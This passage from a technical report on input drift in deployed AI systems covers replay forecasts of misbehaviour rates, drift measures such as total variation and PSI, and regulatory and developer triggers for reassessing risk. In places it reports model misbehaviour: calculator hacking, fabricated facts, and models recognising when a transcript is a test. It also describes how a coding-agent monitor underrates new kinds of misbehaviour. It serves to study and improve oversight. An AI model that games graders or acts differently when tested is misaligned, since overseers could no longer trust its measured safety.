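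With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

The factor of 2.5 is more useful for drift monitoring. With the model held fixed, no category's rate differed by more than about that factor between the two samples of traffic, which were about ten weeks apart. The figure is rough, though. If the forecast used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 represents three or four cases, too few to give a precise ratio. The conversations also contain earlier replies by whichever model was in service, so the factor combines changes in what users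 ask with changes in the assistant's earlier replies.

Replay is harder for agents that edit files and call other services, because the new model's actions must not affect real systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might still tell the two apart.

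### Weekly variation and older data

The study also comes close to a natural experiment in which one model stays in service while its traffic changes, which the constructed shifts could not provide. For the median category, the misbehavior rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between models, so the largest changes came with new models.

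Users may not be responsible for all of the variation within a model's time in service. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample averages about 15,000 conversations a week, so if the weekly rates come from that sample, a misbehavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. Its measured rate could easily double or halve without any change in the underlying rate. Williams and colleagues also don't report a measure of how much the prompts changed from week to week, so their results can't show whether misbehavior changed most in the weeks when the inputs did.

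Taken at face value, the weekly variation suggests replaying only the most recent traffic, although the researchers used longer periods for their forecasts. Their test with older data also suggests that recent traffic gives better forecasts. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that LENS also used. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat is about two years older and has different users, so the extra error can't be attributed to drift alone. Replaying WildChat still predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is useful to outside auditors who have no access to OpenAI's logs.

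### The distance between safety tests and real use

One part of the study gives a direct lower bound on TV. GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judged whether each was an evaluation or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations. For every group of conventional tests, which included public benchmarks and private safety tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts as evaluations. TV is at least the difference in any event's probability between two distributions, so the TV between real transcripts and those from any of these groups is at least 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935.

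The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, which gives a lower bound of only 0.003. No classifier result can prove that replayed and real conversations are close, but replaying removes the most obvious difference, which might lead a model to behave better in tests than in use. Neither the gap between conventional tests and real use nor the mismatch Kaur found between benchmark prompts and real queries is drift.

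### Total variation from published usage shares

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic. The table shows each topic's share of messages at two points a year apart. The last row is the remainder, which covers self-expression and unclassified messages.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
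| Writing | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Practical guidance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Seeking information | 0.14 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Technical help | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Multimedia | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.07 | 0.11 | +0.04 |

The absolute changes add up to 0.38, so TV is 0.19. Rounding could change this by 0.01 or 0.02, but sampling noise is small. OpenAI now publishes monthly shares from samples of 100,000 messages, and two such samples from the same distribution over seven topics would have an apparent TV of about 0.005. OpenAI also adds some noise to protect privacy. The series in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, so anyone can repeat the calculation for later months.

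Other published classifications give different values. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares weekdays with weekends, and the trade publication PPC Land reports the coursework and personal shares from the March edition. The rest of Claude's usage is for work.

| Classification | Earlier shares | Later shares | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: work, other | 47%, 53% (June 2024) | 27%, 73% (June 2025) | 0.20 |
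| ChatGPT: asking, doing, expressing | 46%, 46%, 8% (July 2024) | 51.6%, 34.6%, 13.8% (June 2025) | 0.11 |
| Claude: coursework, personal, work | 19%, 35%, 46% (November 2025) | 12%, 42%, 46% (February 2026) | 0.07 |
| Claude: personal, other | 35%, 65% (weekdays) | just under 50%, just over 50% (weekends) | almost 0.15 |

The difference between weekday and weekend use of Claude is about three quarters as large as the change in ChatGPT use over a year. An operator whose reference sample came only from weekdays would measure a total variation distance (TV) of almost 0.15 on the first Saturday, even though the weekday pattern would return on Monday.

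School holidays also shift inputs. According to PPC Land, coursework's share of use fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points where schools were in session. Some of this drift should therefore reverse when term starts. The rise in personal use may last longer, because it came partly from new and more casual users, many of whom arrived during a Super Bowl advertising campaign.

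Drift can also occur when existing users change how they use a system. Chatterji and colleagues found that the fall in ChatGPT's work share came mainly from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. Product releases can cause drift too. The multimedia share spiked in April 2025, after ChatGPT released new image-generation features, and then stayed above its old level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a further rise, to 7.8%, after another image release in April 2026. An operator can anticipate this kind of drift because it knows its own release dates.

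These figures show how loose the basic risk bound is for a real service. With a TV of 0.19, the bound would allow the rate of any misbehavior to rise by 19,000 per 100,000 replies. The largest absolute change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in any of the 20 categories was 142 per 100,000, even though both the model and the inputs changed. The two measurements cover different periods, but even a TV of 0.01 would allow a rise about seven times as large as that change.

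The density-ratio bound is better. Multimedia grew by the largest factor of any topic, about 3.5 (between 3 and 5, allowing for rounding). If the harm rate within each topic had stayed the same, the year's drift could have multiplied the overall risk by at most that factor.

### Why broad categories understate drift

Because grouping inputs can hide changes within the groups, all of these values are lower limits on the TV between the full texts of the messages, provided that the classifier stays the same and the shares are accurate. In the tables, for example, dividing messages only into work and other gives a TV of 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 from six topic groups. The topic shares therefore leave out part of the change, and classifying messages by both topic and purpose would give a TV of at least 0.20.

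Chatterji and colleagues combined their classifier's 24 categories into seven topics, which also hides any shift within a topic. Practical guidance kept a share of 29% and so adds nothing to the total variation distance (TV), but it includes both tutoring and questions about health. If health questions had replaced tutoring, the published shares would be the same, while the risk might be quite different. Topic labels also don't record the language of a request, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English.

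In a finer breakdown, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, the ten most common of which made up 24% of conversations. The Decoder reports that the top ten's share fell from 24% to 19% in the three months to February 2026. These figures give another lower bound on TV, even if we don't know which tasks were in the top ten. No ten tasks together had more than 19% in February, so the ten that led in November must have lost at least five percentage points, and TV was therefore at least 0.05.

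A company with its own logs could measure drift much more precisely. If it compared two samples of a million conversations each, divided among 3,000 tasks, chance alone would produce an apparent total variation distance of at most about 0.03.

TV can also stay small when one kind of request becomes much more common. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If they made up 0.5% of conversations on an average day in May, the difference would contribute only 0.035 to the TV. But bad tax advice from the assistant would do eight times as much damage per thousand conversations on April 14.

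### A scanner update and a screening backlog

Medicine has clearer examples of drift with a known cause. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system that reads mammograms. A software update to the X-ray equipment slightly changed the images. The AI model was unchanged, but its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled. The system needed new decision thresholds for the updated software.

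The women being screened had not changed, so a monitor tracking their ages or medical histories would have missed the problem, but one tracking pixel intensities could have detected it. Whether this was an input shift again depends on whether the input is described as the image or the woman. The updated scanner produced images of a kind the model had not seen before, but the same woman was now more likely to be recalled needlessly. The hospital could also have noticed the problem without labels by counting recalls, although it would have needed follow-up tests to learn how many were unnecessary.

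A second example comes from cancer screening after the COVID-19 pandemic. Many programs had stopped for a time, and when they resumed, more patients had advanced disease. Rotalinti and colleagues report that models needed new thresholds to stay accurate for these patients.

In both cases the inputs and performance changed together, but performance figures alone would not have shown why. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that changed inputs, a changed frequency of disease and a changed definition of disease can each cause the same fall in accuracy. Models that predict sepsis have done badly in hospitals that define sepsis differently. New thresholds may be enough after a scanner update, but a changed definition of disease also makes the old labels unreliable.

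### Missing traffic, changing users and undetected harms

All these measurements leave out some traffic for privacy reasons. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded minors, deleted conversations, users who were not logged in and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions may remove the riskiest traffic, since someone seeking help with a crime has good reason to delete the conversation and may well be banned. If the missing traffic were 30% of the total and five times as risky as the rest, the true risk would be 2.2 times the measured risk.

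A change in the data filter can also look like drift. Chatterji and colleagues had data on users without a login only from March 2025 onward, so they dropped these users from the whole period to keep the shares comparable.

The model and its users also change together. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of hateful replies rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, a factor of 3.3. Replay had predicted a rise from 12.2 to 20.2, a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of about two could come from new kinds of request, flaws in the replay or other changes to the service, and the published rates are not enough to tell which.

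Users also adapt to the assistant, so even a service with no new users would receive different inputs after half a year. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of kinds tried is cumulative and could only have gone up, but the increase in daily messages is a real change in habits.

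A measured rate includes only the harms that a grader recognizes, and graders sometimes also flag acceptable outputs as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's score on hate fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Some of the 20 categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, the grader counts a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. If later models reason less openly, the measured rate could fall with no improvement in behavior.

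A monitor can underrate new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI tested this with the monitor that reads its internal coding agents' transcripts and rates any misbehavior from 0 to 4. It removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unanticipated problem. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen the cases rated lower. OpenAI is developing further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

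Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the calculation assumes that the search finds anything that appears at least ten times. If the search recognized only half of the cases and still needed to recognize ten, the limit would double to about 1 in 17,500. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common.

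This method can't reliably detect rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. Yet it would occur about 260 times a day at the volume Chatterji and colleagues counted in June 2025, which was 2.6 billion messages a day.

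## What rules and monitoring practice require

Regulators and the leading AI developers agree that companies should monitor AI systems after release. However, none of their main rules, guidance documents or safety frameworks specifies an amount of input drift that requires a new risk estimate. The usual triggers for a new assessment are elapsed time, a more capable model, a serious incident or a "material" change in use, and the company usually decides what is material. Commercial monitoring does use numerical cutoffs for drift, but they have no fixed relation to a limit on risk.

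### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow a written monitoring plan. They must collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. An amendment gives the European Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, according to the text as of July 27, 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the monitoring duty itself from August 2026 to December 2027.

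The article does not specify a measure or amount of drift. Under another part of the Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check done before sale, after a "substantial modification" of the system. A change in the inputs alone is not a modification by the provider, so the provider would have to act only if its monitoring showed that the system no longer complied.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the rules for the most capable models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Most businesses that build products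 on these models would therefore have no duties under this part of the code.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable. It must reassess the risks and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

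- A condition has occurred that the company itself named in advance as one that would invalidate the justification.
- The model's capabilities, behavioral tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
- The model's use, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier tests do not reflect real use, or that the assessment was materially inaccurate for some other reason.

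Input drift could count as a change in use or as a reason to doubt the earlier tests. The code doesn't specify how much drift is material, but its first example lets companies set their own threshold. An operator with a margin of 0.005 could write in its report that the justification no longer holds once the operator can't rule out that more than 0.5% of traffic has moved. Reaching that point would then be a ground for a new assessment.

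The code lets companies express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", but nobody can calculate a margin from that. It also requires a safety margin that allows for changes and uncertainties. Its examples of these are improved capabilities, weak testing and safeguards that people get around, and they don't include changed inputs.

The deadlines are also stricter for changes that the company makes on purpose. It must finish the new assessment before releasing the altered model. When a new assessment is needed for another reason, such as drift, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. By comparison, it must send a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

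A signatory must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, but it may skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. An unchanged model would therefore be exempt even if its users had changed completely, and a new assessment would depend on whether the signatory judged the change in use to be material.

Between full assessments, the code requires signatories to run quick evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify, such as a date or a change in who has access. A company could use a drift score as one of these triggers. The code's list of suggested monitoring methods includes privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, which could supply the data for the score.

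### US guidance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, the maker can avoid repeated reviews if the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan in advance. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. As in the EU, the formal trigger is a change to the product. The mammography equipment update described in the previous section changed only the images that the AI system received, so it would probably not have required a new review of that system.

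The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers describe how they will detect changes in performance and investigate the causes, but it sets no general threshold. Dolin and colleagues find the same principle in the agency's 2017 guidance on medical software, which emphasizes continued evaluation with real-world data.

Few makers have publicly documented such plans. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which covered 692 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. The review counted the prospective studies after release that makers had reported. Some makers may monitor their devices without reporting it, so 9% is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

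The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework calls for organizations to monitor AI systems in use and to plan for user feedback, incidents and changes to the system. It leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, and without a set risk limit it cannot specify how much drift is too much.

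### The leading developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties risk reassessment mainly to the calendar. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed.

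Changes in how a model is used can affect some of these assessments. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI systems that organizations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it through wider use. But the policy's rules on timing mention neither incidents nor drift in users' inputs.

A fixed schedule is easy to verify but can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Within either interval, inputs could drift further than the basic risk bound allows. If the change in ChatGPT's topics from July 2024 to July 2025, a TV of 0.19, had been steady, it would have used up a margin of 0.005 in about ten days.

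The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on events to trigger assessments. It covers new frontier models, updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. The last of these requires a new assessment if the earlier one no longer reasonably applies. These examples are all decisions by OpenAI and do not include gradual changes in what users ask.

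In 2026, new evidence about capability led OpenAI to reassess its Astra model. The company had first concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it decided that the model had reached that level, and it announced this in *Path to Astra* on September 1. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also contributed to a wider review of safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

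Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, relies mainly on measuring capability. The company regularly tests its most powerful models and sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. In the original version, from May 2024, the company aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither interval depends on how people use a model after release.

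| | Elapsed time | Capability gains | Incidents | Changed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if material | Yes, including near misses | Yes, if material |
| Anthropic | Every three to six months | Yes, if significant | No separate trigger | In the regular report, or sooner for some internal uses |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No fixed interval | Yes | Not among the listed examples | Yes, if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers the model |
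| Google DeepMind (2025) | Regular tests | Yes | Indirectly, through revised threat models | Indirectly, through revised threat models |

### Safety cases that developers update after release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In most industries, engineers write it before release and seldom revise it. The 2024 paper *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* proposed software that would help developers keep the argument up to date. Developers would attach measurable indicators to the claims in the argument, following practice in the self-driving car industry. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the software would identify the affected claims so developers could revise them.

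This approach suits drift monitoring well. The claim that risk on current traffic is below the limit might rest on a second claim, that drift is smaller than the margin. An upper limit on TV could be the indicator for the second claim. The paper demonstrated the approach on a template for a safety case about cyberattack capabilities, so it does not show how well such indicators would work on a live service.

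Developers have since begun to publish and revise similar arguments for deployed models. Google DeepMind's framework provides for updating safety cases after release, using adversarial testing and revised threat models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, some with several supporting claims. One supporting claim is that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. This depends on who uses the models and for what, so drift could undermine it. Under its policy, though, the company would normally revise the claim in its next scheduled report, whereas under the 2024 proposal an indicator would prompt the revision.

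### The population stability index

Outside these frameworks, many companies measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the shares of each category in two samples:

PSI = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

In the running example, 10% of traffic moved from writing help to computer security. Writing help contributes −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 and security contributes 0.10 × ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.110, so the PSI is 0.13. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means a stable population, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and above 0.25 means a major one.

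These cutoffs come from credit scoring, where lenders compare current applicants with the people whose records they used to build a scoring model. Statisticians usually trace them to Edward Lewis's handbook *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, from the early 1990s. They are a rule of thumb, and nobody derived them from a limit on losses or false alarms.

The PSI cutoffs ignore sample size. When there is no drift, the PSI of two samples with n and m inputs in K categories averages about (K − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). With ten equally common categories and 100 inputs per sample, the average is 0.18, which counts as a moderate change. PSI then has a more than 80% chance of exceeding 0.1 and a nearly one in five chance of exceeding 0.25. With 1,000 inputs per sample, the chance of exceeding 0.1 is less than one in a million. The same cutoff can therefore produce frequent false alarms on a small service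 and miss substantial drift on a large one.

New categories also cause a problem, because the PSI is infinite if a category has no inputs in the reference sample. Analysts commonly replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number is arbitrary and can determine whether the total PSI passes 0.1. If the new category makes up 1% of current traffic, replacing the zero with 0.0001 adds about 0.05 to the PSI, while using 0.000001 adds about 0.09.

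### A product that computes total variation

IBM's *Output drift evaluation metric* (2025) describes a monitoring score based on TV. The software estimates the distributions of a model's confidence scores on the training data and in current use. It then applies the half-sum formula for TV at evenly spaced points along the two curves. For a model that sorts inputs into several classes, the software does this for each class and takes a weighted average. IBM's description gives no value at which an operator should act.

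The score measures changes in outputs, so it can be much smaller than the TV between inputs. This can help, because the monitor ignores changes in wording that don't affect the model. But like Leong's monitor, it can miss dangerous requests that fool a safety classifier. It also uses the training data as its baseline, whereas a safety monitor needs the inputs used for the safety estimate.

### Why a drift cutoff cannot stand in for a risk limit

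A high PSI shows only that the mix of inputs has changed, so Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024) go too far when they say in *What is model drift?* that a model with a high PSI probably needs recalibration or even rebuilding. The table applies four changes to the running example, whose original risk is 0.00185. We assume the operator's risk limit is 0.003.

| Change | TV between categories | PSI | Customary reading | New risk | Within the limit? |
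|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of traffic moves from programming to writing help | 0.20 | 0.29 | Major change | 0.00175 | Yes |
| 10% moves from writing help to computer security | 0.10 | 0.13 | Moderate change | 0.00380 | No |
| 6% moves from writing help to computer security | 0.06 | 0.05 | Stable | 0.00302 | No |
| The harm rate doubles in every category | 0 | 0 | Stable | 0.00370 | No |

The change with the largest drift score makes the system slightly safer, while the three with smaller scores put it over the risk limit. Any cutoff high enough to ignore the first change would also miss the other three, whether the operator uses PSI or TV. If the risk limit were 0.006, all four changes would be acceptable, even though their drift scores would not change.

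A small PSI provides some protection if conditional risks have not changed, because TV is never more than half the square root of the PSI. But the usual cutoff of 0.1 allows a TV of up to 0.158. To guarantee that TV is at most 0.005, the true PSI would have to be at most 0.0001, a thousandth of the cutoff. With four categories and 1,000 inputs per sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.006, so the operator would need far larger samples to verify a PSI that low.

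## When drift should trigger a new risk estimate

A drift score does not show whether risk has risen, so a workable rule for re-estimating risk compares the drift with the margin between the old estimate and the risk limit. Because the data will often be inconclusive, the rule also has to cover that case in advance.

### Setting the margin before release

The operator should fix the risk limit, τ, before release. An operator who chooses the limit after seeing the drift can always pick one that makes a new evaluation unnecessary. The operator should also store the test results for each category and a large unlabeled sample of the evaluation inputs, because later comparisons depend on both.

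Suppose the operator of the four-category assistant has reviewers label 10,000 conversations in each category. To be 95% confident that all four upper bounds hold, the operator computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each category, allowing each bound a 1.25% chance of being too low.

| Category | Failures in 10,000 | Upper bound on harm rate | Share under P | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 5 | 0.00128 | 0.50 | 0.00064 |
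| Programming | 10 | 0.00197 | 0.30 | 0.00059 |
| Health questions | 20 | 0.00326 | 0.15 | 0.00049 |
| Computer security | 200 | 0.0234 | 0.05 | 0.00117 |

The last column adds up to U = 0.00289. With a limit of 0.006, the margin is about 0.0031.

Because the four bounds hold simultaneously, they hold for any mix of the four categories. The operator can combine them with new traffic shares every day without increasing the 5% chance of error, as long as the harm rate within each category has not changed.

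### Lapsed, valid or undecided

The operator then compares the margin with a lower and an upper bound on TV.

If the lower bound exceeds the margin, the old guarantee no longer holds, because U + TV is above the limit. But the risk may not have risen, as in the earlier example where traffic moved from programming to writing help.

If the upper bound is below the margin, the operator can keep the old estimate. For unrestricted text, no sample gives a useful upper bound without an assumption, so the operator should state the assumption next to the result. The assumption here is that the harm rate within each category is fixed, so the overall rate changes only if the categories' shares change.

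In all other cases, the operator can't tell whether TV is above or below the margin. Suppose 2% of the traffic has moved from writing help to computer security. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the lower bound on TV would typically be about 0.0025 and the upper bound about 0.09, and the margin lies between them. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the operator could usually prove that the guarantee had lapsed. But if no traffic had moved, it would take about 690,000 inputs in each sample to prove that TV was below the margin.

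### Who bears the doubt

The rule must specify whether the old estimate remains in force while the matter is undecided. If it stays valid until someone proves it wrong, users bear the risk of an outdated estimate, and an operator who collects little data can rely on it for longer. If it lapses until the operator confirms it, the operator cannot rely on it in the meantime and so has a reason to collect more data. Lamaakal and colleagues' controller takes the second approach, since it stops answering automatically when it cannot show that risk is acceptable.

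Whether drift should trigger a new risk estimate can depend on the kind of harm at stake. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) divides a deployed system's failures into those whose damage has a price, such as a mistaken refund, and those too severe to price. It counts the first kind as running costs and sets a fixed limit on the second that no benefit elsewhere can offset. By that reasoning, doubt about a severe harm should count against the system, while an operator may reasonably weigh the cost of a new evaluation against the expected cost of extra refunds. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) makes a similar trade-off for retraining, using forecasts of future performance and allowing for their uncertainty.

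A deadline for deciding also helps. The operator could, for example, commit to labeling a fresh sample if the matter is still undecided after 30 days, and name the person responsible. By contrast, *SoK* (2026) finds that under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, watching for changes to a certified product or its configuration is "nobody's job". A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and its text stays the same after both have changed.

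### Accumulated drift and net drift

Suppose 2% of the traffic changes category every month for twenty months. The monthly changes add up to 0.40, so TV from P can be at most 0.40. It reaches 0.40 if every change is from writing help to computer security, and security requests then make up 45% of traffic. If the same 2% moves to security one month and back the next, TV from P never exceeds 0.02 and ends at zero. If each change goes in a random direction between the two categories, TV from P typically ends up near 0.09.

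Whether the old estimate still holds depends only on the net drift from P, because the operator measured the risk on P. Adding up monthly drift measurements also adds up their noise. With 1,000 inputs per sample, two months with identical traffic show an apparent TV of about 0.027, so twenty comparisons would add up to about 0.54 even if nothing had changed.

The sum of the steps is still useful when the operator has had to delete the original inputs or wants to plan ahead. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* treats drift as a continuous path toward an unobserved future distribution and caps its drift bounds at 1. An operator who is confident that at most 2% of traffic shifts each month can calculate that the margin of 0.0031 will last at least four days.

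Reweighting the old results does not justify replacing the reference, because the harm rates still come from the old labels.

Seasonal traffic drifts away from P and comes back. If the risk limit applies to the yearly average, the operator can compare a full year of traffic with P. If it applies every day, the estimate has to cover the most dangerous season. Suppose a popular university course raises the share of security requests to 12% every September. The bounds in the table then give a total of 0.0044, so the operator can approve that month in advance. Comparing this September with last September helps the operator find unusual changes without triggering an alarm every year, but the comparison is informative about risk only if the estimate also covered last September's traffic.

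### The trigger in the running example

Let s be the share of computer security requests, and suppose that any increase comes from writing help. The reweighted bound on the current risk is

0.00289 + (s − 0.05) × (0.0234 − 0.0013).

It reaches the limit of 0.006 when s is about 19% and TV is 0.14. The plain rule, U + TV ≤ τ, triggers when s is 5.3% and TV is 0.0031, after about 1/45 as much drift.

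| Rule | Security share at which it triggers |
|---|---|
| U + TV exceeds the limit | 5.3% |
| U + TV × highest category bound exceeds the limit | 18.3% |
| Reweighted bound exceeds the limit | 19.1% |
| Actual risk exceeds the limit, if the measured rates are exact | 26.3% |

If 2% of the traffic moved to security each month, the plain rule would trigger in the first week and the reweighted bound in the eighth month. More labels would hardly help the plain rule, which would trigger at 5.4% even if the operator knew that the risk under P was exactly 0.00185.

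The second rule in the table does nearly as well as reweighting here because the traffic moved to the most dangerous category. Reweighting has a clearer advantage when traffic moves between safe categories. If every writing request turned into a programming request, TV would be 0.50, but the reweighted bound would rise only to 0.0032.

The operator also has to estimate the current shares. With a sample of 10,000 current requests, allowing for sampling error lowers the trigger to an observed share of about 18.5%. The estimate adds a second 5% chance of error, so the combined bound holds with 90% confidence. An operator who repeats the check needs an anytime-valid bound on the shares.

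The trigger should also leave time to repeat the full evaluation, which takes 80 days at 500 labels a day. If the share of security requests is rising by two percentage points a month, it will rise by about five more points in that time, so the operator should start the evaluation when the share reaches 14%.

The reweighted bound assumes that the harm rate for each type of request has not changed. When security requests make up 15% of the total, the bound is 0.0051 and the rule does not trigger. But if the harm rate for security requests had since doubled to 0.04, the actual risk would be 0.0068, which is over the limit, and we could not detect this without new labels.

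### A robot certificate with a reserved buffer

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* applies a similar rule at every step of a robot's movement. A safety filter keeps the robot away from obstacles by adding an allowance for prediction errors. A large allowance is safe but slows the robot down, so the method tests smaller ones while the robot moves. It certifies an allowance when the data show that, at some point during the test, the chance of an error larger than that allowance was below a level α.

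That statement is about the past. In an example with simulated stock prices, the method correctly certified a level of daily loss, but the chance of a larger loss later rose back above α. To use a certificate now, the controller needs evidence that the chance is still below a higher limit, α₀. The difference α₀ − α is a buffer, equivalent to the margin between U and τ.

At each step, the controller calculates how much the risk could have increased since the test, given the changes in the robot's state and controls and a limit on changes in outside disturbances. If the possible increase fits within the buffer, the controller may use the certified allowance. Otherwise it switches to a large allowance that engineers already know is safe. It keeps the certificate and may use it again if the possible increase shrinks, for example when the robot returns to familiar conditions. New tests start at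 fixed intervals to provide newer certificates.

The researchers simulated 200 trips through a maze for each combination of settings, with the risk limit α₀ at 30%. The risk never exceeded α₀ under any version of the method. Under two other adaptive methods, it exceeded α₀ at least once on 99.5% and 65.5% of trips, but those methods are designed only to keep the average frequency of large errors near the limit.

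The effect of a larger buffer depended on how tight the limit on risk increases was. With α at 25%, the version with the tightest limit used an average allowance of 52% of the fallback, and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The version with the loosest limit averaged 97%, so its certificates were almost useless. Lowering α to 20% doubled the buffer but made the test harder to pass. The average allowance fell to 82% with the loosest limit and rose to 61% with the tightest. For an AI operator, this suggests that a larger buffer is most valuable when the available limit on risk increases is loose.

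The method needs a known limit on how fast the risk can rise. Engineers can derive one from a robot's dynamics and a bound on disturbances, but nobody has an equivalent for chatbot users. The same arrangement can still work with the reweighted bound. If security requests rose to 20% of traffic and then fell to 10%, the old estimate would lapse and later become usable again, as long as the harm rates had not changed.

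### Letting drift decide when to buy labels

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) presents an early method for deciding when to pay for labels. The method combines unlabeled inputs with a small number of expert labels and requests more when it needs them to check the model's accuracy. It requests labels more often when the estimated accuracy is close to the lowest acceptable level, so a model well above that level needs few.

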